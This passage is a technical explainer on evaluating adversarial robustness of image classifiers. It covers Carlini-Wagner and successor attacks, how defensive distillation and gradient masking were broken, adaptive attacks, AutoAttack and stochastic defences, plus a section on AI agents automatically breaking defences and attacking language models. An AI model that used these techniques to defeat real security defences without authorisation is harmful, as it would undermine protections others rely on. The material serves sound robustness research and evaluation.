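The main competing L2 attack was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, moves the input to where the nearest class boundary would be under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so the fair comparison is with Carlini-Wagner results for the easiest target classes. DeepFool's mean distortion was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, the latter five times the Carlini-Wagner figure.

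That fivefold gap depends on the network and perhaps on the implementation. When Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, DeepFool needed 0.18 and Carlini-Wagner 0.15. On a larger network, the gap was nearly fourfold, with DeepFool at 0.51 and Carlini-Wagner at 0.13.

The L∞ version had less of an advantage, and the iterated version of FGSM did slightly better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, at 0.0078.

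Newer attacks find equally small changes much faster. One is Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), proposed by Rony and colleagues, which has no *c* to tune. It keeps the image at a set distance from the original, then reduces that distance by 5% after a success or increases it by 5% after a failure. With 1,000 gradients per image, DDN reached a mean distortion of 0.148 on CIFAR-10 in 48 seconds for 1,000 images. Carlini-Wagner, with up to 10,000 steps for each of nine values of *c*, reached 0.154 in half an hour. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner was slightly better, with a mean distortion of 1.40 against 1.42.

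### How to read a Carlini-Wagner result

The attack sets no limit on distortion, so it should succeed on every image however robust the model is. In the tests by Rony and colleagues, it succeeded on 100% of images for both an undefended CIFAR-10 network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but the mean distortion was 0.13 for the undefended network and 0.69 for the trained one. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean or median distortion, or a curve of accuracy against distortion. If an unbounded attack doesn't reach 100% success, they take this as a sign that it was applied incorrectly.

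The mean distortion can mislead when some attacks fail, because it usually covers only the successful ones. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) explicitly defines it this way, since a failed attack has no distortion to measure. In the comparison of penalties above, the margin between probabilities has a lower mean distortion than the logit margin (3.22 against 3.47), but only because it failed on 56% of cases, which were presumably harder.

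Rony and colleagues give another example, with the hardest targets on MNIST. The full attack always succeeded, with a mean distance of 2.54. A version with a fixed *c* and 100 steps succeeded only 31.7% of the time, although its mean distance was almost as low, at 2.61. For untargeted attacks, they also report a median that counts each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image, which keeps failures in the result.

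Too few steps make a model look more robust than it is. When Rony and colleagues cut the untargeted attack to four values of *c* with 25 steps each, the mean distortion rose by about 25% on both datasets. If a baseline were attacked with the full search and a defence with the short one, a defence that did nothing would therefore appear to increase the distortion by about 25%. Published settings vary this much. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used at most 100 steps per value of *c* on CIFAR-10 and 200 on MNIST. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the results change.

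A fixed *c* can also bias a comparison between models. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) mentions fixing *c* as a way to speed up the attack. But adversarially trained networks often need a higher *c*, so a value that works on the baseline may fail on the defence even though a larger one would succeed.

Targeted and untargeted results aren't comparable. On the same undefended CIFAR-10 network, mean L2 distortion is 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. A paper that used untargeted attacks on its baseline and random targets on its defence could report almost double the distortion even if the defence improved nothing.

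The easiest-target mean also depends on clean accuracy, since misclassified images count as 0. This CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so leaving out the misclassified images would raise its mean from 0.17 to about 0.21.

Even with the same settings on paper, the software can make a large difference. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared attack implementations with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each by how close it came to the smallest distortions that any of the attacks had found, with 100% for a perfect match. These are the scores of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack in five libraries, with success rates below 99% in brackets:

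| Library | Undefended CIFAR-10 network | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8% | 68.8% (61.2%) |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 84.4% (72.9%) |

Two of these libraries changed the algorithm. According to its documentation, Torchattacks leaves out the binary search over *c* to save time, and its defaults are *c* = 1 and 50 steps. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a version that replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search, and simplifies the search over *c*. A paper that names only "the Carlini-Wagner attack" could be referring to any of these versions. Papernot and colleagues ask authors to report the library's version number and every setting, because a good result may come from a robust model or a weak implementation of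 the attack.

The best implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack are still fairly strong. On the undefended network, the top one scored 96.0%, compared with 98.0% for DDN and 98.9% for a targeted variant of PGD. But Cinà and colleagues list the L∞ version among the five weakest L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Turning distances into robust accuracy

To compare a Carlini-Wagner result with a PGD result, we can count the images whose distance is larger than ε. Correctly classified images on which the attack fails also count as robust. Here are five made-up images with an L2 budget of 0.5:

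| Image | Original label | Result of the attack | L2 distance | Robust at ε = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | success | 0.18 | no |
| 2 | correct | success | 0.46 | no |
| 3 | wrong | not needed | 0 | no |
| 4 | correct | success | 0.62 | yes |
| 5 | correct | failure | – | yes, but suspect |

The robust accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. A paper could also report the same run as a success rate of 75% (three of the four correctly classified images) or a mean distortion of 0.42. Image 5 needs to be rechecked, since an unbounded attack should have found an adversarial example. If a longer search finds one at a distortion of 0.40, robust accuracy falls to 20%.

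Rony and colleagues made this conversion for real networks. At ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner distances gave a robust accuracy of 0.2% for the undefended network, 57.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and 67.9% for Rony and colleagues' own network, trained on DDN examples. Adding DeepFool and DDN and keeping the smallest distance for each image lowered these accuracies to 0.1%, 56.1% and 67.6%.

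The conversion works for untargeted robustness only if the distances are untargeted. If the attacks are targeted, we need to take the smallest distance over all the wrong classes, because a random target class can be much harder to reach than the nearest one.

The budget must also use the norm that the attack minimised. An L2 distortion of 0.3 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L∞ norm from 0.005 to 0.3, depending on how it is spread over the pixels, so L2 results can't replace an L∞ test at 8/255. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) used the L∞ version and counted how many adversarial examples needed a distortion above 0.3 on MNIST, or above 2/255 or 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack was so slow that the test covered only 100 images per network. With 100 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is enough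 to hide a modest difference between two defences.

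## Why strong attacks became the standard for robustness claims

Carlini and Wagner built their attack partly to test defensive distillation, which in 2016 looked like one of the few defences that worked. Earlier attacks almost never fooled a distilled network, but theirs always did. The case shows how a weak test can make an ineffective defence look excellent.

### How defensive distillation works

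Distillation trains one network to imitate another. The first network labels the training images with its own probabilities, called soft labels, and the second learns from these instead of the correct classes. For example, a badly written 7 might get the soft label "7 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.4", which shows that the two digits look alike. Researchers had used the technique to shrink large networks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by keeping both networks the same size and adding a temperature *T* to the softmax:

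$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at *T* = 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at *T* = 20. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
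3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network smoother, so that small changes to an image would barely affect its output. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising *T* shrinks the gradient of every probability with respect to every pixel. They suspected that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said the idea needed further analysis.

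Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which ranks the input values by how much they would help a chosen target class and changes the most useful ones by a large amount. The attack stops when the network outputs the target class or when 112 values have been changed. They ran it on 100 images per dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. At temperature *T* = 20, its success rate was 1.34% on MNIST and 16.76% on CIFAR-10. With the best temperature, the defence reduced the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed little at *T* = 20, from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

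### Why the earlier attacks failed

The argument about smoothness assumes that the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. Carlini and Wagner explain that a network trained at *T* = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by *T*. Step 4 then removes the division and leaves the large logits.

A distilled network might give an image logits of 300, 100 and 0. During training, the softmax divides them by 100 and returns probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At test time, without this division, the second class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. This saturation probably explains the fall in gradients, by a factor of up to 10³⁰, that Papernot and colleagues measured and took as a sign of smoothness.

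An attack can still change the predicted label despite the saturation. If a change to the image would turn an ordinary network's logits from 3 and 1 into 1 and 3, the same change would turn logits 100 times larger from 300 and 100 into 100 and 300, so both networks would make the same mistake.

Rounding stopped every attack that relied on the network's probabilities, including DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used. It also stopped L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack, which worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it an objective based on logits.

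Another version of JSMA used logits and failed for a different reason. It gives changes in all logits equal weight, even for classes the model has no chance of predicting, and larger logits make this flaw worse. For example, if changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 and the logit of one of these classes by 15, the attack does not change the pixel.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

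The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids both problems because it works on the logits and compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class. It succeeded on every image against networks distilled at *T* = 100, in all three norms. The table gives the mean distortion for random target classes.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
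| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner call the benefit of distillation marginal. That seems fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distortions by about 80%. Even so, the mean L∞ distortion of 0.023 is below the usual budget of 0.031.

Carlini and Wagner also checked whether a higher temperature helps. In the original work, the success rate of JSMA on MNIST fell from 91% at *T* = 1 to 24% at *T* = 5 and 0.5% at *T* = 100. When they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, they saw the same rapid fall with JSMA. With their own L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distortion was −0.05, practically zero. Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often but did not move the adversarial examples any further from the original inputs.

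Carlini and Wagner also tested distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a high confidence parameter κ, so that it misclassified the images by a wide margin, and then ran the same images through a distilled network. At κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified practically all of them. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

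Carlini and Wagner recommended testing future defences by running a powerful direct attack and by trying to transfer high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network. They hoped that "our attacks will be used as a benchmark in future defense attempts".

### Gradient masking

Like the networks trained on single-step attacks, defensive distillation masks gradients. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also classes defensive distillation as gradient masking, and mentions that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with its numerical instability.

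Gradient masking is easy to produce, even by accident. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. As a pixel moves from 0.46 to 0.54, its rounded value stays at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56, changes the network's input to 0.6, so an attacker who finds the right pixels in another way can still fool the network.

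The 0.45% success rate was probably an accurate measure of how often one version of JSMA worked, but not of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, so one working attack is enough to refute a defence.

### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, testing against iterative attacks such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner had become standard practice, and new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defence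 was used without adversarial training. They partly broke the other, reducing accuracy to 55% on MNIST.

Defences made gradients useless to an attacker in different ways, and each called for a different attack. Some defences were random, which calls for averaging the gradient over many random draws. Others cleaned the image through a long series of repeated computations, and the gradient vanished or exploded as it passed back through them. Against these, the attack can restrict its search to images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, so it doesn't need to differentiate through that step.

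The remaining defences contained steps with no useful gradient, like the rounding above. Athalye and colleagues attacked these with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces such steps with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. If a step barely changes the image, the approximation can leave the image unchanged. In the rounding example, a pixel at 0.54 enters the network as 0.5. The attack computes the network's gradient at 0.5 and applies it to the original pixel. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises the pixel past 0.55 and the rounded value jumps to 0.6. The gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration, but it is accurate enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

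The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and cascade adversarial training kept 15% at ε = 0.015. The researchers behind cascade adversarial training had already tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported only about that much accuracy. Because they used a strong attack, their reported result was less impressive than those in most of the other papers, but more accurate.

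### Thirteen more in 2020

Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline.

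Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. But they reported every defence they had initially selected. They also contacted each defence's authors, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

These attacks needed no new techniques. The problem was usually how the original authors had used existing ones. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, with little thought about how their own defence differed. Others had optimised a loss function that didn't match the attacker's goal. For example, if a defence rejects any image that a detector flags, an attack that only maximises the classifier's error may produce an image that the detector rejects, even if a less extreme image would have fooled both. A better optimiser can't fix this,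 because the image with the highest loss is one that the detector rejects.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining some defences with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used during training often fails to find adversarial examples, the network learns to resist only that weak attack.

One of the thirteen defences, *k*-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch different neurons on and off and the output changes abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues suggest considering attacks that use only the model's outputs for functions like this. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

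### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test can still catch many of the ordinary mistakes, such as a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for this purpose in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, returning to the best point found so far.
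- **Targeted APGD with a logit-based loss.** This aims at several wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, so AutoAttack also contains a minimum-distortion attack.
- **Square Attack.** This changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

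The logit-based loss, called the difference of logits ratio, avoids the weakness that defensive distillation exposed. In its untargeted form, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified image with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the value is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −100/200, which is the same, so a network can't weaken the attack just by making its logits larger.

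RobustBench, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack as its standard attack. It fixes the test images, norm, attack and budget, using the customary budgets for CIFAR-10. It also distributes many of the trained models so that others can attack them. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, and stochastic models, for which AutoAttack has a separate mode. If someone finds an attack that reduces a listed model's accuracy further, RobustBench can show the lower figure.

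AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, which makes results easier to compare. But a defence can resist all four and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence.

### Does it matter which attack we use?

Athalye and colleagues used PGD for L∞ and Carlini-Wagner for L2, and argued that the choice of optimiser matters far less than the decision to use an iterative attack. The tests by Cinà and colleagues mostly support them. Their score for an attack on one network is

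$$\frac{\rho\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where ρ is the network's clean accuracy and *A* is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε. *A*\* is the same area when we keep the best result of any attack for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which that combined attack leaves no image correctly classified. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, *A* = 0.036 and *A*\* = 0.030, the score is 0.054/0.060, or 90%. These are the average scores of some L∞ attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks:

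| Attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 97.6% |
| APGD | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% |
| APGD, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version | 77.5% |
| FGSM | 62.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 62.5% |

The basic iterative method, from 2016, is only three points behind the best attack, while FGSM, which takes a single step, is almost 35 points behind. But an iterative attack also needs enough iterations. Carlini-Wagner's usual settings require far more than the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes, so its low score is partly due to the limit. The Toolbox version of APGD starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it reaches the limit sooner.

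The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of optimiser. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, one implementation of APGD scored 95.9% and another 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that the better one used the difference of logits ratio as its loss, while the other used cross-entropy.

There is still good reason to run a minimum-distortion attack alongside AutoAttack, because RobustBench tests each model at one budget per norm and so can't show whether a defence fails just above 8/255.

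The case for Carlini-Wagner is weaker than it was in 2016. In L2, its best successors on CIFAR-10 were DDN and APGD, which both scored 92.9%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per image, first doubling or halving ε and then narrowing the range. For L0, the best attack was σ-zero, from 2024, with 98.4%. The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner was in neither the top five nor the bottom five. It is probably most useful now for comparison with older papers, with DDN or a similar attack providing the main estimate. No attack reached 100%, which is another reason to combine several.

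### AI agents as attackers

Adapting the attack to the defence is the most laborious part of a strong test, and AI agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do it. The researchers searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code and were able to run 51 implementations from 46 of them. They added 24 cleaner versions of known defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial examples. It succeeds if these examples reduce the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

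Their agent gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends this to an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in their March 2025 tests, 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences passed these four stages respectively. Some random defences failed at the first stage because their outputs didn't match exactly from run to run, so the model failed to identify its correct code as correct. When gradients were obfuscated, the agent could take steps but never found the right fix. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, but this reflects the models' limited programming ability and isn't evidence that those defences are robust.

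A few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, reported higher success rates:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from messy code. AI models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

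Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some of the benchmark's defences with poor settings, so a successful attack doesn't settle whether the original method works. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some of the defences could be robust by the benchmark's measure. For instance, PGD left the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with slightly more than half its clean accuracy, so that attack would not have counted as a success.

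Still, the results weaken the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Agents have also begun to invent new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that defences should, at a minimum, be tested against this kind of automated search.

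## What counts as a correct answer when the model is random

A single wrong answer shows that an attack on a deterministic network has succeeded, but a wrong answer from a stochastic model could also be due to chance. Before counting correct answers, we need to know how the model forms its answer and how many wrong answers count as a successful attack.

### Where the randomness enters

Stochastic models differ in what they draw at random for each prediction:

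| Place | Example | What the model draws |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Random rescaling | A new size and position for the image |
| Activations | Dropout left on at test time | Which neurons to switch off |
| Weights | Bayesian network | A full set of weights |
| Choice of model | Randomised ensemble | Which of several networks answers |

The number of possible random draws varies enormously between defences. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a rescaling defence that resizes each photograph to a random width from 200 to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331. If the padding can put the image in any position, there are about 775,000 possible results. A randomised ensemble of two networks has only two, so we can compute its average behaviour exactly. With random noise on every pixel, the possibilities are practically unlimited,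 so we can only sample them.

Many recent defences also randomise the input. Before classifying an image, they purify it by adding noise and then using a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. DiffPure, the best-known example, uses a diffusion model.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, give a definition that fits all these cases. A stochastic classifier is a function *f*(*x*, Θ), where *x* is the image and Θ is a random vector containing everything the model draws. For dropout, Θ lists the neurons to switch off. For a randomised ensemble, it is the number of the chosen network. The function returns one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest expected score:

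$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[f(x, \Theta)\big]$$

This expectation is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the model estimates it from *S* draws θ₁, …, θ<sub>S</sub>:

$$\hat{F}_S(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x, \theta_s)$$

### From draws to a label

Not every stochastic model averages its scores. Some answer from a single draw, and others take a majority vote, in which each draw votes for its top class. These rules can give different labels for the same draws. In this made-up example, a model makes three draws, and each number is the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog":

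| Three draws | Average logits | Average probabilities | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −1, −1 | cat (lead of 1.0) | cat (51%) | dog (2 of 3) |
| 5, −2, −2 | cat (lead of 0.33) | dog (59%) | dog (2 of 3) |

When a model averages logits, one very confident draw can outweigh two less confident ones, whereas in a vote every draw counts equally. The distinction matters for randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image. Däubener and Fischer point out that one version averages the scores, while another picks the class that the model is most likely to assign to a noisy copy. They note that their results apply directly only to the first version.

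Gao and colleagues describe a stricter rule, *match all*, under which the model answers only if every draw gives the same label and otherwise rejects the image. They consider it too strict for their tests because even clean images often fail it. For example, if each draw labels a clean image correctly with probability 0.98, all ten draws are correct only 82% of the time.

The number of draws per answer depends on how much the draws vary. According to Gao and colleagues, one is enough for most defences with few possible draws, a defence that crops random patches uses 30, and defences with more randomness use 500 or more.

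### The averaged classifier as the target

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) argue that a robustness test should evaluate *F* itself. Each draw is random, but *F* is deterministic because every image has one expected score per class. If the test estimates *F* from too few draws, an image that *F* classifies correctly can get the wrong label by chance, and the test counts this as a successful attack.

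Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 from draw to draw. If the leads follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong label is about 40% with one draw, 21% when 10 draws are averaged and 0.1% when 150 are averaged.

Iterative attacks make the problem worse if they check for success after every step. If the model has an independent 2% chance of randomly mislabelling the image at each check, an attack that left the image unchanged for 50 steps would still count as a success 64% of the time.

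Hill and colleagues saw this kind of instability in their own defence, which purifies images with 1,500 small random updates guided by an energy-based model of what natural images look like. With about 10 draws, many images received different labels from one estimate to the next, but with about 150 the same images were consistently classified correctly. Earlier papers had typically used either one draw or 10 to 30.

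Their test therefore uses 15 draws to compute each gradient and look for possible errors, then a separate 150 draws to confirm each apparent success. Using 150 draws for every gradient would have taken far too much computation. Even with this check, they thought some successes in attacks lasting hundreds of steps were probably due to leftover randomness.

Averaging does not always make a model look better. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked three purification defences with PGD on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They saved the adversarial images and classified them with one draw and with the average of 50:

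| Defence | Clean, 1 → 50 draws | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 88.82% → 93.33% | 43.53% → 41.76% | 70.00% → 77.65% |
| Discrete diffusion | 82.55% → 90.79% | 41.56% → 35.48% | 64.71% → 68.23% |
| Energy-based model | 75.88% → 84.51% | 8.43% → 6.08% | 41.96% → 41.76% |

Du and colleagues explain that using more draws makes the model more likely to return the answer that most draws give for each image, whether that answer is right or wrong. This fits the table, where averaging raised every accuracy that was above 50% and lowered every one below it.

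More draws also make the result easier to reproduce. In three trials on the same 60 images, the robust accuracy of the continuous diffusion defence had a standard deviation of 5.36 percentage points with one draw and 1.67 with 50. The first figure is high largely because there were so few images. With one draw for each of 10,000 images, randomness in the draws would add at most half a point to the standard deviation, though the result for any single image would still be unreliable.

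The argument for evaluating *F* is convincing if the deployed model averages many draws. The defence of Hill and colleagues would then need 225,000 updates per prediction (150 draws of 1,500 updates each), and a user might not want to run that many. Randomised ensembles are partly meant to avoid this kind of computation. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) presents running one randomly chosen network per prediction as a way to use an ensemble with limited computing power. Averaging all the networks would give a different model that needs more computation.

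If the deployed model uses a single draw, a wrong label from an unlucky draw is a real error. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) therefore measures success by the expected accuracy on each image. If an ensemble picks one of two networks with equal probability and the attack fools only one of them, expected accuracy on that image falls from 100% to 50%, which counts as a successful attack. There is still no agreed rule for stochastic models in general, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to treat randomness in these tests as a matter of debate.

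### One image, four scores

Suppose an adversarial image has two possible classes, and the model classifies it correctly with probability 0.4 on each independent draw. The table shows how often the model would pass under four rules, and includes two easier images for comparison.

| The model passes if | 0.4 per draw | 0.6 per draw | 0.95 per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw is correct | 40% | 60% | 95% |
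| Most of 101 draws are correct | 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| All ten draws are correct | 0.01% | 0.6% | 60% |
| At least one of ten draws is correct | 99.4% | 99.99% | over 99.9% |

The first image could therefore count as almost perfectly robust or almost completely broken depending on the rule, although every row uses the same model and attack. A deterministic model would score either 0% or 100% on an image whichever rule we chose, so the choice of rule can decide which model wins a comparison.

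The one-draw rule fits an attacker who gets a single try at a model that answers from a single draw. Averaged over a test set, it gives the share of attacked images that the model would classify correctly. The majority rule fits a system that takes a majority vote over several draws before answering. An attacker with one try at that system has to fool most of the draws, so 2% is the right figure for the first image.

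The all-ten rule fits an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, give the example of logging in to an account. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, add that a login system may block the attacker after about ten tries, but someone sending spam or phishing messages can often retry without limit. A realistic test of the spam or phishing case would need more than ten tries.

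The last rule, under which the attacker has to win ten times out of ten, fits a system that accepts a label only if ten draws agree. The ten draws would all be correct only 0.01% of the time and all be wrong 0.6% of the time, so the 99.4% consists almost entirely of images that the system would reject without classifying. This may be good enough for a security gate, but not for a car that has to recognise a road sign.

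Real defences show large gaps between these scores too. Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with ten draws per image:

| | Average over draws | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 52.73% | 31.05% |

A deterministic network with 45% robust accuracy would score lower than DiffPure on the first measure and higher on the second. The all-ten score also needs its own clean baseline, because nearly a quarter of the images failed the all-ten rule without any attack.

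We can't calculate the second column from the first. If every attacked image had the same 52.73% chance of being classified correctly, ten correct draws in a row would happen 0.17% of the time. The measured 31.05% is far higher because the draws tend to agree on some images. On 46.3% of the images, the attack at 8/255 succeeded on some draws and failed on others, and these are the images where retrying helps.

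Testing each image once is a poor measure of a random model's robustness to an attacker with ten tries. Suppose the model classifies an image correctly on half of its random draws. The image either passes or fails a single test, so its estimated robustness averages 50%, but its chance of surviving ten tries is about 0.1%. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate requires at least as many test draws per image as the attacker has tries.

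Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with more accurate gradients. Its robust accuracy was 17.19% when all ten draws had to be correct and 39.45% under a majority vote of the ten. They recommend the majority vote as a defence and criticise the average over draws because it mixes failures of individual draws with the robustness of whole images. Their objection is fair if the system takes a vote, but the average is still the right measure if the system answers from a single draw and the attacker has only one try.

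### Repeated tries and fixed seeds

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this risk is a reason to avoid randomness in deployed models. They call it the *Nag Factor*, after the way children keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label the model returns for each try, and doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the model.

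If a stochastic model classifies an image correctly with probability *p*, and the draws are independent, it classifies the image correctly on all *N* tries with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. For *p* = 0.9, this falls to 35% after ten tries and 0.003% after a hundred. The fixed-seed version uses the same random values every time, so it always gives the same answer to the same image, and resubmitting an image it classified correctly will not produce an error.

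Lucas and colleagues write that *p<sup>N</sup>* can't exceed the fixed-seed version's chance of being correct. This is true on average over seeds, but not for every image and seed. With *p* = 0.9, one seed in ten gives the wrong answer. A model fixed to one of those seeds fails on that image every time, while the random version still has a 35% chance of answering correctly on all ten tries. Averaged over all seeds, the fixed-seed version's chance of being correct is 90%, however often the attacker resubmits the image.

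They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, in the version that takes a majority vote over *n* noisy copies of the image. They first ran the underlying classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. Then they shuffled the labels into groups of *n* and took the majority label in each group as one prediction. With *n* = 100, this gives 1,000 predictions per image, from which they estimated *p* and then *p<sup>N</sup>*. The fixed-seed version used the same noise for every image, so it needed only one prediction per image for each *n*.

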